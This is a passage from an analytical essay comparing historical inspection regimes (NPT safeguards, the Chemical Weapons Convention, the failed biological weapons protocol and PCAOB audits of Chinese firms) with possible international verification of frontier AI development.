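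Smaller decisions may provide evidence sooner. The final version of the October export controls could include licences for international safety testers, and the Ministry of Justice could allow a developer to send safety records to a foreign regulator. WAICO's council can also create subsidiary bodies, including one to check how well members test their own models. China's vote on creating such a body would be informative because China is one of the few members with frontier developers.

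## Nuclear power: West German, Japanese and Brazilian objections to inspectors

China has not yet had to decide whether to admit international inspectors to its AI companies. West Germany and Japan faced a similar decision about their nuclear companies in the late 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty, which took effect in March 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it is not diverting civilian uranium or plutonium to bombs.

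West Germany and Japan hoped their young civilian nuclear industries would compete abroad, and they objected strongly to the inspectors. Both eventually accepted them, on terms that shaped nuclear inspection for the next quarter century.

### Why West Germany and Japan objected

Both countries feared industrial espionage. Rolf Ramisch, a West German disarmament official, told Australian diplomats in May 1968 that his country's industry was most worried about plants that make and process nuclear fuel. Small adjustments to the fuel could be worth a great deal over the long term, according to the diplomats' cable to Australia's Department of External Affairs (1968). An inspector weighing uranium might learn about those adjustments and tell a competitor. Bunn (2006), one of the American negotiators, recalls in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* that West Germany and Italy also opposed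 IAEA inspection partly because some of the inspectors could be Soviet citizens.

The other objection was that the burden was unequal. The nuclear-weapon states did not have to admit inspectors, so their companies would keep their secrets and avoid interruptions. An Italian official worried that France would attract nuclear investment if it escaped inspection, according to an official history of the negotiations released by the U.S. Department of State (2018). Countries had previously accepted inspection in return for help, such as a reactor or fuel. Under the new treaty, they would have to accept it on top of giving up nuclear weapons, as Goldschmidt notes in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

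Some American officials suspected that West Germany had a different motive. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), a briefing paper for an American visit to Bonn, attributed all of West Germany's problems with the treaty to its reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons permanently while the Soviet Union opposed German reunification. Japan said in 1973 that it was waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm before it ratified the treaty. But the Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008) reports documents indicating that the government really wanted to avoid upsetting members of the ruling party who favoured a Japanese bomb.

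Even so, the fear of espionage was probably genuine. Ramisch named particular kinds of plant and explained what a competitor could learn there, which is not what I would expect from someone using secrecy as an excuse. He also contradicted his own ambassador, who had just said the issue was dead. But a government can have a real worry about its factories and still use it to delay a treaty it dislikes for other reasons.

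### The American and British offers

President Lyndon Johnson answered the complaint about unequal burdens on 2 December 1967. He promised that, once inspections under the treaty began, the United States would let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. American and British companies would then run the same risk of espionage as their German and Japanese competitors.

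Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, called Johnson's offer "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation credits the two offers with helping to win over the main industrial countries, although the Soviet Union refused to make one of its own (*Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*).

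Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official who chaired the IAEA's board, thought the gesture was mostly psychological. The United States and Britain would decide which plants to exclude, and he compared them to a traveller who can choose which suitcase customs officials open. He also doubted that the IAEA would spend much on inspecting countries that already had the bomb.

Inspecting every eligible plant in the United States and Britain would have doubled the cost of the IAEA's inspections, because the two countries had about as many such plants as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Australia proposed full inspections only for plants that had advanced designs or mattered in international competition. West Germany, Japan and Italy endorsed the idea.

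The American agreement took effect in December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's speech. The United States listed more than 200 plants, and the IAEA initially chose two power reactors and one fuel factory for full inspection. By the end of 1984, the agency had selected every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, for either inspection or a lighter scheme based on records and design information. Ramisch had worried about the same kind of plant in Germany.

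Goldschmidt was therefore right that the total burden would be small, but Australia's proposal put much of it on companies that competed with the Germans and Japanese. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, before the United States had carried out its promise to accept inspections, so both countries joined because of the promise and not because of actual inspections.

The offers also did little to reduce the risk of espionage. Ramisch was still worried five months after Johnson's speech, and U.S. Department of State records show that the Japanese welcomed the American offer but were not entirely satisfied. The risk remained even if rivals shared it, so negotiators also had to limit what the inspectors could see.

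### Euratom's place between the plants and the IAEA

West Germany already accepted foreign inspectors from Euratom, the nuclear organisation it had founded with France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Euratom legally owned the fissionable material in its members' civilian plants, and its members wanted the IAEA to treat Euratom's inspections as sufficient. The Soviet Union, which wanted above all to be sure that West Germany had no bomb, dismissed this arrangement as "self-inspection".

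An American official suggested a solution in which Euratom's inspectors would act like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants who periodically check the books. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, contributed wording that let countries conclude inspection agreements "either individually or together with other States", which allowed for Euratom without naming it.

Bunn and his Soviet counterparts had no authority to agree to any of this. They wrote a joint draft, and each side told its own government that the other had proposed it. A version of the draft became the treaty's article on inspection.

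The two sides still disagreed about how much checking IAEA inspectors would do. In November 1967, a senior American official concluded that West Germany was trying to keep them out of the Euratom countries altogether, and advised against accepting this. The Euratom members then used ratification as leverage. When West Germany signed the treaty in 1969, it declared that inspection procedures must not affect the rights of Euratom or its members and that it would postpone ratification, according to the text in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020).

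Under the agreement that Euratom and the IAEA signed in 1973, Euratom keeps the accounts of nuclear material and inspects the plants, and the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings, partly by sending its own inspectors. Euratom thus gained roughly the status of a national inspection system, while the Soviet Union got IAEA inspectors into West Germany.

Japan had no regional organisation to protect it from IAEA inspections. In 1969 it argued for equality with the United States, but after meeting strong resistance it asked instead for the same treatment as Euratom, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s papers* (2012). Japan's own agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1977.

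### What the model agreement let inspectors see

In 1970 and 1971, nearly fifty governments helped draft a model for these agreements, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). Diplomats call it INFCIRC/153, after its circular number. It covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whereas earlier inspections covered particular plants or shipments. In exchange, it limits how closely inspectors can look.

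A country's government must run a national system that records how much nuclear material each plant receives, holds and ships, and the IAEA checks that system with its own measurements. For example, if a plant starts the year with 900 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, it should have 920 kg left. If inspectors find 917 kg, they ask whether measurement error could explain the missing 3 kg. They don't need to know how the plant makes its product to do this calculation.

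Routine inspectors may therefore have access only to the accounting records and to "strategic points", which the IAEA and the government agree on in advance for each plant. At these points, such as the entrance to a process and the store at the end of it, inspectors can measure the material or check seals and cameras. If a step in the process is commercially sensitive, the government can ask the IAEA to draw a boundary around it and measure only what goes in and comes out.

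The agreement also protects confidential information. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and may not pass it to other governments or companies. It must be willing to study especially sensitive designs on the country's premises, without taking copies to Vienna.

A government can refuse any inspector the IAEA proposes. The agency sends the person's name, nationality and qualifications, and the government has 30 days to reply. It can also withdraw its acceptance later. West Germany could therefore turn away a Soviet inspector without rejecting inspections altogether. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the IAEA's board can consider what to do. Governments may also send escorts with the inspectors, provided the escorts do not delay them.

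Finally, the agreement caps routine inspection, counted in days on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours. The caps depend on *E*, the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput, measured in "effective kilograms", which give more weight to material closer to being usable in a bomb.

| Type of plant | Maximum inspector-days a year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 | 50 days for one reactor |
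| Plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √*E*, or 450 if that is higher | 400 kg of plutonium: 600 days |
| Other plants, such as most fuel factories | 100 + 0.4 × √*E* | 400 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4% (*E* = 640): about 110 days |

Plants with 5 effective kilograms or less get at most one routine inspection a year. In the table's examples, the plutonium plant may receive over five times as much inspection as the fuel factory, although the factory handles a thousand times more material by weight. The formula concentrates inspectors where a diversion would be most dangerous and lets companies predict how much disruption to expect.

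Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA oversees private nuclear plants mainly through governments, even though its own inspectors enter the plants. The agency makes its agreement with the government, tells it when inspectors are coming, and holds it responsible for the accounts of nuclear material. The agency cannot fine a company or close its plant. If the agency cannot verify that nuclear material is still in peaceful use, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

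### The Hexapartite project: access to centrifuge halls

Enrichment plants were harder to inspect from agreed points. They spin uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, connected by pipes into groups called cascades, to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. A company has commercial reasons to hide its centrifuges, and showing them to inspectors could also help another country build a bomb.

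Inspectors who stayed outside the cascade hall could weigh the uranium entering and leaving, but the operator could still bring in undeclared uranium or rearrange the pipes to produce weapons-grade material. Six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) worked on this problem with the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project from 1980 to 1983.

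They agreed to admit inspectors to the halls for a small number of unannounced visits, in plants that enrich uranium to no more than 5%. A large plant might receive four to twelve visits a year. Once the inspectors ask to enter, the operator has up to two hours to let them in, which is enough time to cover sensitive equipment but not to rebuild a cascade. The inspectors follow an agreed route, look for changes in the pipework and can check the enrichment of the gas.

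The United States accepted the same procedure for its new centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, as its competitors had for theirs. It added the plant to the list of eligible plants in July 1983, and the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation records that IAEA inspectors had limited, unannounced access to the halls until July 1985, after the government had cancelled the project.

The project eased the transparency–security trade-off by considering which evidence inspectors needed, so that companies could safely accept more inspection. Inspectors could tell what a plant was producing from its pipes, without seeing inside the centrifuges, which would mostly have shown how good the engineers were.

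### Brazil's screens at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges that its navy had developed. It had hidden the machines behind panels about two metres high and refused to remove the panels for IAEA inspectors. Brazilian officials said the centrifuges contained valuable technology that the country had developed itself.

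The IAEA wanted a better view of the centrifuges because it had to verify that Brazil was not diverting uranium or producing more highly enriched material than it declared. Few governments seriously accused Brazil of building a bomb, and the United States publicly said it had no such concern. The greater worry was that Iran, whose enrichment programme was already under investigation, could ask for screens too. Some outside analysts suspected that Brazil wanted to hide similarities between its centrifuges and European designs.

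The two sides reached a compromise in late 2004. Brazil kept the centrifuges hidden but reduced the screening so that inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around them. Inspectors could combine what they saw with measurements of the uranium entering and leaving. The plant began operating in 2006.

Brazil acted as would be expected of a government protecting a secret. It objected to inspectors seeing particular machines, accepted inspection of the rest of the plant, and settled once the procedure protected what it said it wanted to protect. The settlement does not show whether the secret was a Brazilian invention or a borrowed one, which the inspectors did not need to know.

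### Iraq and the cost of checking only what a country declares

In late 1967, before the treaty existed, US Deputy Assistant Secretary of State Farley identified the main weakness of this approach, which was that inspection covered only declared plants and would not work against a deliberate secret programme. He argued that it therefore gave only "marginal additional assurance" and suggested replacing the binding article with a statement that inspection was desirable. The US arms control agency disagreed, partly because even limited inspection would reassure countries about their rivals.

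Iraq proved Farley right about the gap. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad during the 1980s and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much broader powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret enrichment programme, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Bunn notes that Iraq had also tried to make a weapon with enriched uranium from its research reactors, so even material that inspectors had counted was not entirely safe.

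West Germany and Japan were only partly responsible for this failure. Their demands helped confine routine visits to strategic points, but earlier inspections had also covered only declared plants and shipments. INFCIRC/153 allowed "special inspections" elsewhere if the IAEA thought a country's information was inadequate, but the agency had to consult the country first and could not force its way in if refused. In 1993, North Korea rejected a request to visit two suspected sites.

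The IAEA's board approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. Countries that accept it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of undeclared enrichment. Governments can still ask for managed access to protect secrets, as they can in inspections of chemical plants.

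Japan brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force in 1999, and Germany and other EU countries followed in 2004. Brazil has long refused to sign it. Brazilian governments have argued that the country already accepts enough inspection, and that nuclear-armed states should disarm before asking other countries to accept more. They also want to protect the navy's centrifuge and submarine technology. West Germany and Japan raised similar objections in 1967.

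Countries may decline the protocol without breaking the NPT, and Brazil's refusal is not evidence of a secret programme. But because of that refusal, the IAEA can conclude only that the material Brazil has declared remains in peaceful use. The protocol would also let the agency look for evidence that the declaration is complete.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A nuclear fuel manufacturer feared that an inspector would notice a small improvement in its process, and an AI developer has the same commercial reason to hide its training methods. Several of the nuclear protections could also work in data centres. A government could keep a register of AI chips for inspectors to check, agree on a few measuring points in each building and limit the number of inspection days. It could also refuse inspectors from a rival country.

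The unequal burden is a weaker parallel because with AI it would fall on different countries. Under the NPT, the most powerful states wrote rules that mainly bound everyone else, and the American and British offers were a way to obtain other countries' signatures while giving up fairly little. Inspection of frontier AI would fall mainly on the United States and China, which are also the countries best able to refuse it. If countries without frontier developers promised to open their laboratories, Washington and Beijing would gain very little in return.

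Inspectors can also detect missing nuclear material more easily than a stolen AI model. Removing uranium or plutonium from a plant leaves a shortage, and an inspector who finds one knows that something needs explaining. Somebody can copy an AI model's weights without changing the original, so even a perfect inventory would not reveal the theft. Nuclear accounting is imprecise, though. Ramisch warned that the 1–2% uncertainty in the IAEA's measurements, applied to the plutonium expected in 1980, would amount to enough for several hundred weapons. The Australian diplomats commented in their cable home that he seemed to overlook that most of the plutonium would be unsuitable for weapons.

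AI chips are a better counterpart to nuclear material than models are. Belfield, who proposes an "IAEA for AI", notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the AI supply chain, while each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could therefore have a good idea of how many advanced chips exist and who bought them. He accepts that the comparison would be much less useful if developers could train powerful models with less computing power or spread the work across many sites.

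Counting chips shows how much computing a developer could do, but the same chips can run a harmless chatbot or train a dangerous model. At Resende, inspectors could learn what they needed from the pipes while the centrifuges stayed behind screens. An AI inspector could likewise check power use and network traffic to see whether a large training run was under way. But to find out whether the resulting model could help someone make a biological weapon, the inspector would have to test the model itself, which is what the developer most wants to protect.

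## Chemicals and biotechnology: American acceptance of one inspection treaty and refusal of another

In April 1997 the Senate voted 74 to 26 to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspections of American companies. The largest chemical manufacturers supported it. In July 2001 the government rejected a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have sent international inspectors to American laboratories and drug factories.

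Party politics explains little of the difference between the two decisions, although Bill Clinton was president for the first and George W. Bush for the second. George H. W. Bush's administration had signed the chemical treaty in 1993, and a Republican-controlled Senate later approved it.

### How the chemical treaty reaches private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans chemical weapons and lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check private plants that could make them.

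The OPCW deals with companies through their governments. Each member has a national authority that collects declarations from companies, passes them to the OPCW and accompanies the inspectors. Britain's authority is part of the energy department, DESNZ, and gets its powers over companies from a 1996 act of Parliament. In the United States, the State Department leads the authority, while the Commerce Department deals with private companies and escorts the inspectors.

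The treaty sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and their closest ingredients, which members may make only in small amounts for purposes such as medical research. Companies that make more than a set amount of the less dangerous chemicals must declare them, and larger producers may receive routine inspections.

| Chemical | Declaration above (per year) | Inspection possible above (per year) | Notice | Longest visit |
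|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiodiglycol (Schedule 2), an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Phosgene (Schedule 3), a First World War weapon now used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A routine inspection starts with a briefing of up to three hours on the plant's activities, safety rules and confidential areas, according to guidance from India's National Authority CWC. The inspectors then visit the site, question staff and read records. They compare what they find with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The escorts stay with them and help settle disagreements about what they may see.

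### Managed access, step by step

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection under the procedure in the convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that these inspections can take place at any site, declared or undeclared, so even a company that makes no chemicals could be inspected.

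Suppose one country accuses another of making a nerve agent in a drug factory. The accuser gives the OPCW the factory's location and the reasons for its suspicion. The accused government learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border. No inspector may come from either country.

The two sides first agree on a boundary around the site. The government may propose a wider boundary than the accuser wanted, but it must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. During the negotiation, the inspectors can photograph vehicles leaving the factory and take air and soil samples outside it. They may not search employees or their private cars, so somebody could carry out a small item.

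Before the inspectors enter, the government points out what it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The factory can then remove papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can ask the inspectors to set their instruments to report only whether a sample contains banned chemicals or related substances, which would hide the recipe for an unreleased drug. In a large complex, the inspectors might visit a few randomly chosen buildings instead of all of them.

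The government must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is innocent. If the inspectors are suspicious of a covered vessel, the factory could lift part of the cover or let them look in from the doorway. Managed access therefore gives the government some control over how it answers the accusation, but no right to conceal a violation.

### Why the large manufacturers supported inspection

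The chemical industry helped write the rules. Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told senators that his members had at first shared many of the worries of the treaty's critics. They worked on the inspection and record-keeping procedures and tested them "over and over again", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. The U.S. Commerce Department revised its declaration forms after the association and others commented on them.

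Staying out would also have been expensive. From 2000, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and they needed assurances about how non-members would use Schedule 3 chemicals. The association estimated that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports. Enough countries had already ratified the treaty for it to take effect without the United States, so American companies would have lost customers to German and Japanese competitors that accepted inspection.

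Even so, some senators seemed surprised that a chemical lobbyist wanted the treaty, according to an industry leader in Remillard (1997), *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*.

Smaller companies were less enthusiastic. Dixie Chemical, for example, made no scheduled chemicals but would have had to declare its organic ones. Its representative told a U.S. Senate hearing on 15 April 1997, published as *Chemical Weapons Convention*, that an inspector watching a reactor could learn the temperature, pressure, catalyst and ingredients. Dixie's business depended on processes that nobody else knew, so it had more to fear than a large producer of a common plastic, whose competitors could already buy the process or read about it.

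Some companies misunderstood what the treaty required. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, expected to spend up to $500,000 a year reporting substances such as hydrogen, chlorine and ammonia. None of these is an organic chemical or appears in the treaty's schedules, and the company admitted it did not thoroughly understand the treaty.

Kathleen Bailey, a weapons specialist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had better evidence of the danger. In government trials, chemists took soil and water samples from just outside an industrial plant and, using the same type of instrument that OPCW inspectors would bring, identified the plant's product and some details of its process. Limiting what the instrument displays would help, but Bailey warned that traces of the sample would remain inside it. The company could keep the exposed parts, at a cost of about $15,000 per inspection. An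 inspector could also wipe a surface with a handkerchief and take the handkerchief home.

### The exceptions of 1998

The United States needed a domestic law before inspections of American companies under the treaty could start. Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) that October, and OPCW teams began visiting American companies in 2000.

But Congress added an exception for national security. The U.S. Code allows the President to "deny a request to inspect any facility" if the inspection may threaten the country's security interests. Managed access already let the government protect particular rooms and equipment, but this clause lets it keep inspectors out altogether. The wording covers both routine and challenge inspections.

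The second exception bars the OPCW from sending samples abroad for analysis. That answers part of Bailey's concern, but it also makes the results less convincing to other countries. If inspectors found something suspicious in an American factory, the accuser would have to trust an analysis done in the United States. Congressional Research Service (2002) reports that the treaty's supporters objected to both exceptions and feared that other countries would adopt similar ones.

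No president appears to have used the power to refuse. The most likely occasion would be a challenge inspection, and no member has ever requested one in any country. A refusal would also be hard to keep secret, because the President must report to Congress on inspections every year, partly in unclassified form. It is less clear whether other countries copied the exceptions, but if one did, the United States would be in a poor position to complain.

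The Senate had already added another obstacle in 1997 by requiring the government to obtain a criminal search warrant if the owner of a challenged site refuses entry. Such a warrant requires evidence of probable cause, which Bailey pointed out an accusing country does not have to provide. The treaty allows for such constitutional limits but still requires the greatest possible access.

### The rejected protocol on biological weapons

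The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not provide for inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to improve confidence that countries were obeying the ban. By 2001 the chairman of the negotiations, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages to a 218-page compromise. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories, and created an international organisation to visit some of these sites at random and investigate suspected violations.

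On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley announced that the United States could not support the proposed Biological Weapons Protocol "even with changes". Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, argued mainly that the inspections would not find weapons. A limited number of factories make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands.

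Under the protocol, governments would have declared some of these sites, and inspectors would have visited only some of the declared sites. If a country had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 500 and received 50 visits a year, inspectors would see one site in 200 each year. A government that wanted to hide a weapons laboratory would presumably put it at a site it did not have to declare, so inspectors would be even less likely to find it.

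American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information. In terms of the transparency–security trade-off, Mahley was claiming that no amount of access would be enough, however well inspectors protected secrets.

He added that inspections could expose the American biodefence programme, the most extensive that any participant had described. Declaring all of it would reveal too much, but exempting parts of it would let a cheating country use the same exemptions to hide its own work.

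Another of his major concerns was confidential business information. A drug factory's capacity can show how large a market the company expects, and the arrangement of its equipment can show why it is more efficient than a competitor's. Because such information looks ordinary, a company would have to cover a great deal to protect it, and rivals could then point to the covers as evidence of guilt. This makes managed access difficult, because it works best when a company can identify a few sensitive objects.

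The main American drug industry group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, had opposed routine and random visits during the negotiations. It was more willing to accept investigations prompted by evidence of a violation. Its members faced no trade restrictions like those that had worried the chemical manufacturers, and had little to gain from proving their innocence to inspectors.

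### How the protocol's supporters replied

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Supporters generally accepted that random visits would miss many sites, but saw the visits as one of several measures, alongside declarations and investigations, that would make cheating riskier. Mahley's argument about random visits does not apply to an investigation based on intelligence about a particular laboratory, because inspectors do not have to choose that laboratory by chance.

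They also compared the protocol with having no inspections at all. In a State Department transcript, Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, conceded that the text was clearly imperfect but thought that completing it would improve American security. That seems right if the protocol would have done little harm, but it is less obvious if weak inspections would have made cheating governments appear compliant.

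The European Union expressed regret the next day, according to Agence Europe's *Union regrets United States' rejection of draft protocol on biological weapons* (2001). Other countries' demands were also an obstacle. Some delegations wanted members to abolish their separate export controls on biological technology, and one wanted to remove the protections for business secrets. The talks might have failed over these demands even if Washington had accepted Tóth's text. They collapsed that summer, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

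### New talks on biological verification in 2025 and 2026

The American position seemed to change in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw the speech as a political opening that other countries should use.

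The administration has added little detail since then. In December 2025 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told diplomats in Geneva how AI could help fill in reporting forms, flag troubling research and screen DNA orders. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), he said that AI might eventually support verification measures, and he closed by calling for new thinking on verification without connecting it to AI. The United States submitted no paper explaining the president's system.

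The BWC Working Group, which the convention's members created in 2022, has made more progress. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed a second group to develop verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones. The new group would consider declarations, site visits and investigations of alleged violations, and any measures would have to protect national security and proprietary information.

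The members failed to adopt the report in December 2025, but by the end of the August 2026 session they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text, including almost all the details of what the verification group would discuss. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the countries that had objected in recent sessions. The United States also raised questions about the words "legally-binding". The last session starts on 7 December 2026, and any country can block the result because the group decides by consensus.

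Even if the members agree, the result will be more negotiations rather than inspections. Under the 2025 draft, the new group would report to a conference that CBW Events expects in 2032. The convention's permanent office has four staff, compared with roughly 500 at the OPCW. CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025) estimates that 20 days of meetings a year would cost about $600,000, or 30% of the convention's annual budget, not including the cost of inspectors.

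### Which difference mattered most

| | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Limited number of relevant plants, with recognisable equipment | Thousands of possible sites that look much alike |
| Value of secrets | High for specialty producers, lower for makers of common chemicals | High for drug companies and biodefence |
| Industry support | Large manufacturers in favour, some smaller ones opposed | Main drug industry group against routine and random visits |
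| Penalty for staying out | Trade limits and lost exports | None |

The value of trade secrets is by itself a weak explanation for why the United States accepted one treaty and refused the other. Dixie Chemical had as much reason to fear inspectors as many drug companies did, and Bailey's trials showed that its fear was reasonable, but the Senate still approved the chemical weapons treaty. Drug companies may have had more secrets at stake on average, but Mahley insisted that no change to the text of the biological weapons protocol would have satisfied the United States, presumably not even stronger protection for those secrets.

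Detectability is the explanation that best fits the government's decision. Mahley said that the United States had voiced the same doubts since 1995, under President Clinton, who supported the chemical treaty. In the speech rejecting the protocol, Mahley reaffirmed American support for the chemical treaty and its inspections. The Bush administration was evidently willing to let foreign inspectors into American factories when it thought they could detect violations.

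Refusing biological inspections was much easier, however, because it carried no such penalty. The chemical treaty was about to restrict American exports if the United States stayed out. The biological talks needed American consent, so Washington's refusal ended them, leaving no organisation for its competitors to join and no market for its companies to lose. The United States also kept the 1972 ban on biological weapons, whereas senators who disliked chemical inspections could not reject them without also staying out of the new chemical weapons ban.

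Industry support probably followed largely from these two differences. Chemical manufacturers had a reason to make inspection workable, and their sites were distinctive enough for them to agree on what inspectors should look for. Drug companies had neither such a reason nor such distinctive sites. Their opposition reinforced the government's doubts but probably did not create them.

Poor detectability may not be the only reason for the American objection. If it were, a government that now promises reliable AI verification should be comfortable with binding inspections based on it, but in August 2026 the United States was still questioning the possibility of such inspections. In the 1998 exceptions, Congress also kept the final say over inspections that officials expected to work.

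AI companies resemble chemical manufacturers while training their largest models, because training needs big, recognisable data centres. Once a model is finished, people can run copies in many ordinary buildings, and inspectors would face something closer to the problem Mahley described. The trade penalty would also be harder to reproduce for AI, because buyers would have fewer alternatives. Chemical importers could buy from Germany or Japan if the United States stayed out, but countries that closed their markets to American AI developers would find few comparable models, most of them Chinese.

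## Audit firms: China's refusal and later acceptance of American inspectors

The chemical treaty's trade limits helped bring the United States into an inspection scheme. In 2020, Congress used a similar threat against China, which had kept American audit inspectors out for more than a decade. China let them in two years later.

Congress created the inspectors' agency, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. The law requires it to inspect every accounting firm that audits companies listed in the United States, including firms based abroad. The PCAOB works in more than 50 jurisdictions, and according to a Federal Register notice, foreign audit regulators have cooperated "with rare exceptions".

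Inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) mainly read an auditor's working papers, which record the evidence behind its opinion on a company's accounts. If a company reports $1 billion in sales, for example, the papers should show which sales the auditor checked and what it did about any that looked wrong. The PCAOB can also question the auditor's staff and impose penalties. These powers give a body that answers to the US government direct oversight of Chinese audit firms.

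### Why China refused

In the 18 months to June 2020, 17 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong signed audit reports for 202 companies worth about $1.8 trillion, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Disclosure Considerations for China-Based Issuers* (2020). The commission regulates American stock markets and supervises the PCAOB. The companies included state-owned oil producers and private technology companies such as Alibaba. Many of the auditors belonged to international networks such as KPMG and PwC, so China was mostly protecting the companies they audited.

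China's main stated reason for refusing inspections was secrecy. An oil company's audit papers might describe its reserves or its contracts with the armed forces, and an internet company's might contain customers' personal data. In 2009, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the SEC's Chinese counterpart, restricted American access to audit documents on national security grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) points out that Chinese officials have wide discretion over what counts as a state secret. Outsiders therefore could not easily tell which papers deserved protection.

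The other reason was sovereignty. Under Article 177 of China's Securities Law (China Daily's translation, *Securities Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2019), foreign regulators "shall not directly carry out investigation and evidence collection" in the country. The article also bars anyone from giving them documents about securities business without the consent of the CSRC and other relevant authorities. Decree 835 later gave the government a broader way to stop firms from cooperating with foreign regulators.

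Article 177 did not cause the refusal, because it took effect in March 2020 and the PCAOB had been unable to inspect audit work in China satisfactorily since 2007. The article lets the CSRC arrange cooperation with foreign regulators, so Beijing could admit inspectors without changing the law.

Until 2020, China faced few consequences for refusing, because its companies could raise money in New York without having their auditors inspected. The PCAOB and Chinese regulators signed a memorandum in 2013 and tried a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB judged the access insufficient and the talks stalled. In 2021, the PCAOB complained that Chinese officials would allow access only under a cooperative agreement, but kept taking positions that prevented the two sides from finalising such agreements or fully carrying them out.

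### The threat to close the New York market

President Trump signed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act on 18 December 2020. Under the act, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign government is preventing full inspections. The SEC then identifies the listed companies that use the affected auditors. It must ban trading in the shares of any company it identifies three years in a row. The first year that counted was 2021, so the first bans could have come in 2024.

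The act put pressure on Chinese companies that they could not easily escape without their government's help, because their auditors in China needed official permission to hand over the papers. It also left the SEC little choice about imposing a trading ban. A ban would also have hurt American shareholders and stock exchanges, and a regulator free to weigh those losses might have kept postponing it, as American regulators had in effect done since 2007.

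In December 2021, the PCAOB formally determined that China was obstructing it. By August 2022, the SEC had identified more than 160 China-based companies, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *U.S. and Chinese Regulators Reach Agreement on Oversight of Audit Firms* (2022).

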